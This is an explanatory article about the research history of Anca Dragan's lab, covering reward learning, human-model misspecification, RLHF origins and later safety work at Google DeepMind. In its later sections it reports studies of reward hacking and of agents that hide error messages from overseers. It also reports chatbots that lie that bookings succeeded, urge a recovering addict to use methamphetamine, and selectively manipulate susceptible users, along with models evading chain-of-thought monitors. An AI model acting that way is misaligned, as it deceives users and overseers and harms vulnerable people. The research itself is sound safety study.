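As in the off-switch game, switching the robot off is evidence against what it was about to do, and here the robot can also learn not to do it next time. Because all the formulas have the same form, a robot can multiply them to combine a demonstration with a later push. It can also work out which kind of feedback to ask for. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, demonstrations were most informative at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine adjustment.

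A robot that infers preferences from a person's choices can go wrong because it usually has to guess which options the person had. In a comparison the options are known, but in a demonstration the robot assumes that the person could have produced any motion. If someone can't steer the arm smoothly, the robot may interpret their jerky path as a preference even though they don't like it.

The framework's treatment of pushes came from an earlier study. Robots had traditionally treated a push as a disturbance, so if someone pressed down on an arm that was carrying a mug too high, the arm went back up as soon as they let go. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, had the robot learn from the push and replan the rest of the task. It bends its planned path $\xi_R$ to fit the push, takes the result $\xi_H$ as what the person intended,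 and updates its estimate of the reward weights:

$$\hat\theta_{t+1} = \hat\theta_t + \alpha\big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the sum of the features along a path, and $\alpha$ is the step size. If the intended path keeps the mug nearer the table, the weight on closeness to the table goes up.

Ten people corrected a robot arm that was tilting a cup, lifting it too high or carrying it over a laptop. They used significantly less force and spent less time pushing when the arm learned from their corrections. On a seven-point scale for whether the robot understood what they wanted, the learning arm averaged 5.1 and the arm that didn't learn averaged 1.7. Participants did not find the learning arm any easier to predict. The test was fairly easy, since all ten had technical backgrounds, the experimenters told them what to want, and the robot was given the two relevant features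 in advance. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) later dealt with clumsier pushes, from which a robot may learn things the person didn't intend.

### The lab's part in the history of RLHF

In her 2023 talk *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan recalled work from 2015 and 2016 by Dorsa Sadigh, her co-author on the driving studies. Sadigh asked people which of two behaviours was better and used their answers to learn a reward, a method that Dragan said "later, became known as RLHF".

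The lab began working on comparisons early. *Active Comparison Based Learning Incorporating User Uncertainty and Noise* (Holladay, Javdani and colleagues, 2016), a workshop paper Dragan co-authored, describes a method that let people say when a comparison was hard to judge, and needed fewer questions to reach nearly the same accuracy. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that generated pairs of driving manoeuvres from scratch. It picked the pair whose answer would rule out the most candidate rewards, and found the right reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions.

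The general idea is older than the lab, though. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces modern RLHF to two groups that independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) begins with TAMER, a system in which people scored an agent's actions and the agent learned a reward from the scores.

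*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the paper that researchers most often cite as the start of RLHF, appeared in June 2017, a month before Sadigh and colleagues presented theirs. Christiano and colleagues trained neural networks on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long, and taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of feedback. They say that their algorithm follows work by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, that their way of asking questions follows Wilson and colleagues from 2012, and that their own contribution was to scale the approach up to deep learning. The InterACT Lab comes into their discussion of related work through CIRL, and they say their method could be a special case of it. Dragan's remark is fair if she meant that her group was using the same method at about the same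 time, but RLHF did not begin there.

Christiano and colleagues used the noisily rational formula with two options, but they also assumed that 10% of answers were random. Under the plain formula, the chance of a wrong answer shrinks towards zero as the gap in reward between the clips grows, whereas people sometimes make mistakes however obvious the answer is.

### When the human model is wrong

All of these methods need a model of human behavior, and nearly all use the noisily rational one, which Dragan called "completely wrong" but useful in the same talk. People overvalue the near future and overestimate how much control they have. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that people would have to know exactly what each option is worth even to be noisy in the way the model describes. The noisily rational model is still standard in RLHF, according to *Mitigating Cognitive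 Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), and methods usually give every answer the same $\beta$.

This mismatch between the assumed model and the real one is called misspecification. Chan, Critch and Dragan measured its effect in simulation in *Human irrationality* (2021). In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further off. A robot that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one. Across the simulations, using the wrong model did far more damage than the irrationality. A robot with an accurate model of a person's irrationality could sometimes learn more from them than from a rational person.

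No one will ever have a perfect model of human behaviour, so it matters how quickly errors in the inferred reward grow as the model becomes less accurate. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging result about this.

The discouraging theorem covers any task with continuous actions, any assumed human model and any set of observed actions. However small an error you allow in the model, a person could differ from it by less than that and still lead the robot to infer reward parameters whose squared error is more than half the largest possible.

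In their example, a person chooses a single action between 0 and 1, and a reward parameter $\theta$ describes what they want. They want low actions when $\theta$ is near 0 and high ones when it is near 1. The robot sees the person choose 1 and infers that $\theta$ is about 1. But suppose that when $\theta$ is almost 0, this person overrates a sliver of actions around 1 by a factor of a billion. If the sliver is narrow enough, this quirk hardly changes their overall behaviour, so the robot's model of them is almost exactly right. Yet the quirk best explains the observed action, and the true $\theta$ is about 0.

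Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, and the example supports their view. The proof places the quirk exactly on the actions that the robot happened to observe. A person with such a narrow quirk would almost never choose an action inside it, so the robot would rarely see the misleading data.

The encouraging theorem adds a condition called strong log-concavity. Take the logarithm of the probability of an action and plot it against the reward parameter. The curve has to bend downwards everywhere, by at least some amount $c$. When this holds for both the person and the model,

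$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

The left side is the average squared error in the inferred reward. On the right, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, here the person's real behaviour $\pi^*$ and the model $\tilde\pi$, averaged over the situations $s$ that the person gets into. If the divergence is 0.01 and $c = 1$, the squared error is at most 0.02, a typical error of about 0.14. With $c = 0.1$ the limit rises to 0.2, or a typical error of about 0.45, which is not much use if $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1. A better model lowers this limit, but the actual error may not fall with every improvement, so saying that better models guarantee better rewards slightly overstates the result.

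The condition means, roughly, that an action which has become less attractive as $\theta$ rises can't become attractive again as $\theta$ rises further. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. This seems natural for simple choices, but it can fail once people plan ahead. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a 3 × 3 grid, where the value of going up is the larger of $\theta$ and $10-\theta$. Going up is the best move when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Many real actions are like this, worth taking for two opposite reasons. Dragan said the condition "probably is not true of human behavior, but almost". The "almost" is a judgement, and the theorem doesn't cover cases where the condition only nearly holds.

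The experiments are reassuring but small. In grid worlds with simulated short-sightedness or overconfidence, and in a game about landing a spacecraft, small errors in the human model went with small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the landing game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash, and trained a network to imitate them. As they moved the robot's human model gradually from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the inferred reward improved. In each test the robot had to infer only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, whereas a realistic reward could be wrong in many more ways.

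*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) identifies exactly which departures from a human model keep the reward error below a given limit, and concludes that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors. This is consistent with the encouraging theorem, but it shows how heavily that theorem depends on its extra condition. Jeon and colleagues had already warned that a robot with a bad human model might infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

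### Limiting how far a machine optimises

If the inferred reward will always be somewhat wrong, another approach is to limit how hard the machine optimises it. The danger is reward hacking, in which a machine scores highly on the inferred reward by doing things that score badly on the true one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, counts making optimisation robust to errors in the reward among the most important open problems in its field.

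In one simulation in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), a few self-driving cars help to regulate motorway traffic. The designer wants short commutes but rewards average speed, which is sensible because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary traffic. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises average speed makes the cars block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely but the people stuck on the ramps never reach their destinations.

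The definition refers to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is "$r$-correlated" if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Requiring a positive correlation rules out proxies that were never reasonable, such as the true reward with its sign flipped. The base policy's true reward sets a clear but lenient threshold, since a machine that games its proxy and still ends up slightly ahead of the base policy doesn't count. In all five environments tested, the proxy was correlated with the true reward at first, and optimising it drove the true reward below the base policy's.

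They then proved a lower limit on the true improvement. Write $\Delta R$ and $\Delta\tilde R$ for the gains over the base policy in true and proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy:

$$\Delta R \ge \frac{1}{r}\Big(\Delta\tilde R - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, measures how far the new policy's states and actions have drifted from the base policy's. Suppose $r = 0.8$, so that $\sqrt{1-r^2} = 0.6$, and the proxy reward rises by 1 standard deviation. If $\chi^2 = 1$, the true reward must rise by at least $(1-0.6)/0.8 = 0.5$. If $\chi^2 = 4$ for the same proxy gain, the lower bound is $(1-1.2)/0.8 = -0.25$, so the true reward may have fallen.

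The remedy is to penalise drift from the base policy during training. RLHF already does something similar, with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and base policies' choices of action. Laidlaw and colleagues also penalised drift in the states the machine reaches, because small changes in action can add up. In their insulin simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time chose actions close to the base policy's but took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. They also replaced KL with $\chi^2$ divergence, because it penalises very unusual behaviour much more heavily.

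The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
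| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Either penalty prevents the collapse in the second column of scores. The new one does better throughout, and in the glucose simulation it recovers most of the possible gain. But this caution can also limit improvement. In the pandemic row, the policy stays close to a mediocre base and scores far below one trained on the true reward. The scores also slightly overstate how well every penalty would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report the best penalty strength for each method, judged by the true reward, which a real designer wouldn't have. The theorem gives a recommended strength, but calculating it requires $r$, which also depends on the true reward. The new penalty does have the advantage of working over a wider range of strengths.

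The gain in RLHF is small. A chatbot that gives a single reply reaches no later states, so only the switch to $\chi^2$ makes a difference. The "true" reward in that test was a larger reward model standing in for human judgement, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that the larger model could also be hacked with enough optimisation. They expected penalties on states to matter more once language models held long conversations and used tools.

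## What became of the lab's people and ideas after Dragan joined Google DeepMind?

Dragan announced the move at the start of the *Optimized Misalignment* talk on 9 December 2023. After eight years at Berkeley, she was taking leave to become director for AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models. Dragan said that, with AI capabilities increasing, it was time to do alignment work in industry as well. The job covered the current generation of models and later ones, and included building up a safety group in the San Francisco Bay Area.

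In an earlier profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, Dragan was "highly skeptical" that anyone could extrapolate from current progress to general AI soon. She worried instead that capable but narrow tools could have catastrophic side effects. This view is compatible with the later statement, since AI can become much more powerful without becoming general. But when Google DeepMind made its AI Safety and Alignment organisation public in February 2024, with Dragan in charge, the organisation included a new team for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do any task a person can.

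The organisation also had more immediate work, such as stopping Gemini from giving bad medical advice and protecting children who use it. Dragan said at the time that present-day and catastrophic risks often call for the same technical fixes. She also said it was still an open problem how to be confident that a model won't misbehave in some small fraction of cases that testing is unlikely to find.

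### Dragan's job and Shah's

In her Underline biography, Dragan describes leading teams that are responsible for the safety of current Gemini models and prepare for more capable ones. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that published the 2023 talk, lists her as director of AI Safety and Alignment and still an associate professor at Berkeley.

The 80,000 Hours podcast introduces Rohin Shah, a co-author of the Overcooked study, as head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, call his team the main group there working directly on technical approaches to existential risk from AI. The team's previous update, from August 2024, listed it as part of the organisation Dragan led, alongside a group responsible for the safety of current Gemini models.

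Google reorganised DeepMind in the summer of 2026. Demis Hassabis, who had helped to recruit Dragan, became its chair and handed the running of the laboratory to Koray Kavukcuoglu, as Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* announced in August. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) followed later that month. The team in the headline is the AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people, which is separate from Dragan's organisation.

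That team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users, according to *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (Drecksler, 2026), a newsletter item based on *Wall Street Journal* reporting. Staff told managers that moving into the department that handles lobbying would make them less independent and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups staying in DeepMind, but managers refused. Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its products.

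In 2023 Dragan spoke of "collaborating closely with responsibility folks", which suggests that the responsibility group was separate from hers from the start. So the transfer probably left her own teams where they were. It may still affect their work, since Shah and Farquhar say they assess severe risks together with many partner teams.

### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

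Dragan's academic group turned increasingly to language models after the move. For example, *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), co-authored by Dragan and Russell, studies what happens to RLHF when the people giving the feedback can't see everything the model did. In the main example, an AI agent installs software by typing commands, and a person judges it from the log on the screen. The agent can hide any error messages by adding a few characters to a command. The person then prefers the clean-looking log to an honest one that shows an error.

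The mathematics is short. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true value of a policy $\pi$, and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ the average value that people assign to it from what they can see. Write $E^+$ for the average amount by which they overestimate it and $E^-$ for the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi)$$

RLHF that ignores the problem finds the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$. If that policy has a lower $J$ than the best policy, its $E^+ - E^-$ must be larger, because its $J_{\text{obs}}$ is at least as high. People must then overestimate it more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which they call overjustification, or both.

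Suppose an installation succeeds 60% of the time and a success is worth 10. A visible failure is worth 0, and a hidden one is worth −5 because somebody has to track it down later. An honest agent is worth 6 on average and appears to be. An agent that hides its errors is worth $6 - 2 = 4$, but a trusting person rates every run a 10, so RLHF will select it over the honest agent.

Overjustification is less sinister but still wasteful. Suppose a quiet, successful run is worth 10, but the person isn't sure it worked and values it at 7. If the agent fills the screen with evidence of success, the clutter lowers the run's true value to 9, but the person now values it at 9 too. Training therefore favours the cluttered run because the person rates it higher, even though it is worth less.

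This argument applies even if the person is careful. Lang and colleagues assume that the person forms a belief about what happened and then makes a noisily rational choice based on it. If the designer knows what the person could see and accounts for it, the feedback is sometimes enough to recover the true reward. In other cases, two different rewards would produce the same feedback, so collecting more of it can't distinguish them. The designer then has to show people more or ask them something else.

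The study is mostly theory with small illustrative experiments, so it doesn't show how often commercial models learn to hide their errors. I expect the problem to grow as agents take on longer tasks, because people will check a smaller share of the agents' work.

### Models that learn whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked at a different weakness. Companies can train a chatbot on its users' ratings, such as a thumbs-up, as well as on the judgements of paid raters. User ratings are cheap and plentiful, but a user may approve of an answer that harms them.

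The study, which Dragan co-authored, trained small open-weight models on ratings from users simulated by other language models. The four settings were conversations resembling therapy, help with bookings, advice to people considering something risky, and political questions. The models reliably learned to game the ratings. For instance, when the booking system failed, a model would tell the user that the booking had gone through. In a therapy conversation, one told a recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through the week.

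Williams and colleagues then made most of the users hard to manipulate. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. This is close to the open problem Dragan described in February 2024. At that rate, an auditor who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance ($0.98^{50}$) of seeing none with a susceptible user, in which case the model will look fine.

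Two obvious remedies were to continue ordinary safety training alongside the training on ratings and to have a second model filter out bad answers. Each helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes by leaving a subtler kind of manipulation in place.

The study's main weakness is that the experimenters decided which users were susceptible and how they would respond. Real people may give fewer clues or complain more. The basic incentive also exists outside the experiment, though. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and said that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

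### Keeping the models' reasoning readable

In her July 2025 lecture, *What to optimize for*, Dragan connected this kind of problem to her earlier work. She says in the abstract that the lab's experience with objectives is "coming in handy" in making Gemini a useful and safe collaborator.

Dragan's other recent public position, which has less to do with rewards, is that developers must try to keep models' reasoning open to inspection. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Someone who reads it may notice that a model is planning to deceive. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. Dragan was one of many co-authors, who also came from OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and several universities and nonprofits. In 2026 Shah and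 Dragan argued for preserving this opportunity in *The case for reasoning transparency*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, which publishes its authors' own views and not Google's official ones.

The main objection is that a model's written reasoning may not be its real reasoning. Researchers have often found that a model's explanation had little to do with how it reached the answer. Shah and Farquhar accept that this is common, but say it tends to happen on easy tasks, where the model could have answered without writing anything. On a hard task the model needs the text to work out the answer, much as a person needs paper for long division, so the text should be informative. They think the most worrying misbehaviour would mostly involve hard tasks, and report experiments in which models struggled to evade monitoring when they needed the written reasoning.

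This is a good reply, but it shows only that the relevant information has to be somewhere in the text. A reader might still be unable to understand it. Shah and Farquhar rely on models' tendency to reason in ordinary language, which comes from their initial training on human writing. Later training could weaken that tendency, and a new design could let a model do more of its reasoning internally, where there would be no text to read. Shah's team has proposed a measure of how much step-by-step computation a design can do internally, and has applied it to a model that generates text differently from most.

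The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also considers the method fragile and says it should complement other safeguards. It recommends that developers publish tests of how readable their models' reasoning is.

The legible motion in Dragan's thesis became bizarre under strong optimisation. Training a model's reasoning to satisfy a reader could go wrong in a similar way, by producing text that reads well but explains little. Shah and Farquhar say their team has worked out a framework for when developers can train on the reasoning with little risk to its readability.

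Shah told 80,000 Hours that the arguments for catastrophic misalignment make it plausible but not probable, and that developers should see many of the problems coming. He also said that the good behaviour of current models is not much evidence about future ones, because he worries about a model whose arguments people can't follow, or whose reasoning has become alien to them. Being able to read a model's reasoning matters most in the second case.

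### What carried over

Shah and Farquhar say the team has moved towards "landing things in production". It used to avoid working on the alignment of current Gemini models because it considered them a poor guide to future dangers. It now thinks these models probably resemble the systems that will speed up AI research, so progress on aligning one should carry over to the other.

Their summary mentions neither assistance games nor inverse reward design. The method closest to the lab's work is probably Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which addresses reward hacking. Suppose a coding agent writes the tests for a program and then the program itself. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it can gain by writing weak tests, because its program will pass them later. MONA rewards each step only for how good the overseer thinks it is, given its likely future effects, so passing the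 weak tests later doesn't increase the reward for writing them. The agent can still carry out a long plan if the overseer can see why it is useful.

*Correlated Proxies*, the lab's own study of reward hacking, addresses the problem by keeping the new policy close to a trusted one. MONA instead limits how far ahead the agent has a reason to plan. Both methods assume that the reward will be wrong somewhere, which was also the starting point of inverse reward design.

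Like the lab, Shah's team has also studied human error, in this case among people who check whether an AI's statements are true. Evidence found by a second AI helped them a great deal. Adding the second AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much, and their accuracy fell. Such errors are systematic, so the noisily rational model would describe them badly.

Other work originated outside the lab. At OpenAI in 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge. Debate addresses a problem similar to the one Lang and colleagues described, since the second debater has a reason to point out what the judge missed. Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks, and the team's research on the internal workings of language models also came from outside the lab.

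In 2023, Dragan reported "very little progress" after a decade of trying to model human behaviour. She wanted to see whether large language models, which are trained on so much human writing, could do it better, but what became of that hope is harder to trace.

### Former members

The lab's influence has spread at least as much through universities as through Google. According to Dragan's biography, former students have taken faculty posts at MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Princeton, and jobs at DeepMind, Waymo and Meta. Several of these students also had other supervisors.

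| Person | Connection with Dragan | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Doctoral student, shared with Russell and Abbeel | Professor at MIT |
| Andreea Bobu | Doctoral student, 2017–2023 | Assistant professor at MIT |
| Andrea Bajcsy | Doctoral student, shared with Claire Tomlin | Assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon |
| Jaime Fernández Fisac | Co-author, and a student by Dragan's account | Professor at Princeton |
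| Dorsa Sadigh | Co-author; Shankar Sastry and Sanjit Seshia supervised the doctorate | Professor at Stanford |
| Rohin Shah | Co-author while a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI | Head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind |

Dragan introduced Hadfield-Menell and Fisac, who were in the audience for the 2023 talk, as running their own alignment groups. Fisac's work is still close to the lab's. He contributed to the 2026 proof, illustrated with the stacked blocks, that a robot which expects teaching can be easier to correct.

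Bobu wrote a thesis called *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, on a problem that comes before reward learning. A robot can only learn preferences about things it can represent. If someone pushes its arm away from a laptop and it doesn't represent distance from laptops, it will attribute the push to something else, perhaps height, and learn the wrong preference. In 2018 work with Bajcsy, Fisac and Dragan, Bobu had the robot check how well its candidate rewards explained the push. If none explained it well, the robot lowered its estimate of $\beta$, the reliability of the person's feedback, and so learned little from the push. This avoids the wrong lesson, but the robot still doesn't learn that the person wants it to stay away from the laptop. A later project let people teach it the missing feature.

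*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) corrected a fault in the noisily rational formula and won a best paper award at the main conference on human-robot interaction. Suppose a person can reach round an obstacle by three nearly identical paths on the left or one on the right, all equally good. The formula gives each path a probability of 1/4, so it predicts that the person will go left three times out of four, just because more of the listed paths are on the left. Bobu and colleagues made similar paths share their weight, which moves the prediction closer to even odds.

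Bajcsy directs the Intent Lab at Carnegie Mellon. She and a Berkeley professor jointly advised one of its doctoral graduates, Ran Tian, who wrote a thesis on safe and aligned robots in the era of foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) and went to Nvidia's self-driving research group. Scott Emmons and Erik Jenner, who co-wrote the study on partly hidden behaviour, had joined Google DeepMind by July 2025.

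The InterACT Lab has continued. Dragan's biography says she runs it while on leave, and her Berkeley collaborators continued to publish with her in 2025. AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant, and *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* both came out that year. The latter takes up her interest in assistants that help people without having to infer what they intend, which she had listed in the Future of Life Institute profile before joining DeepMind.
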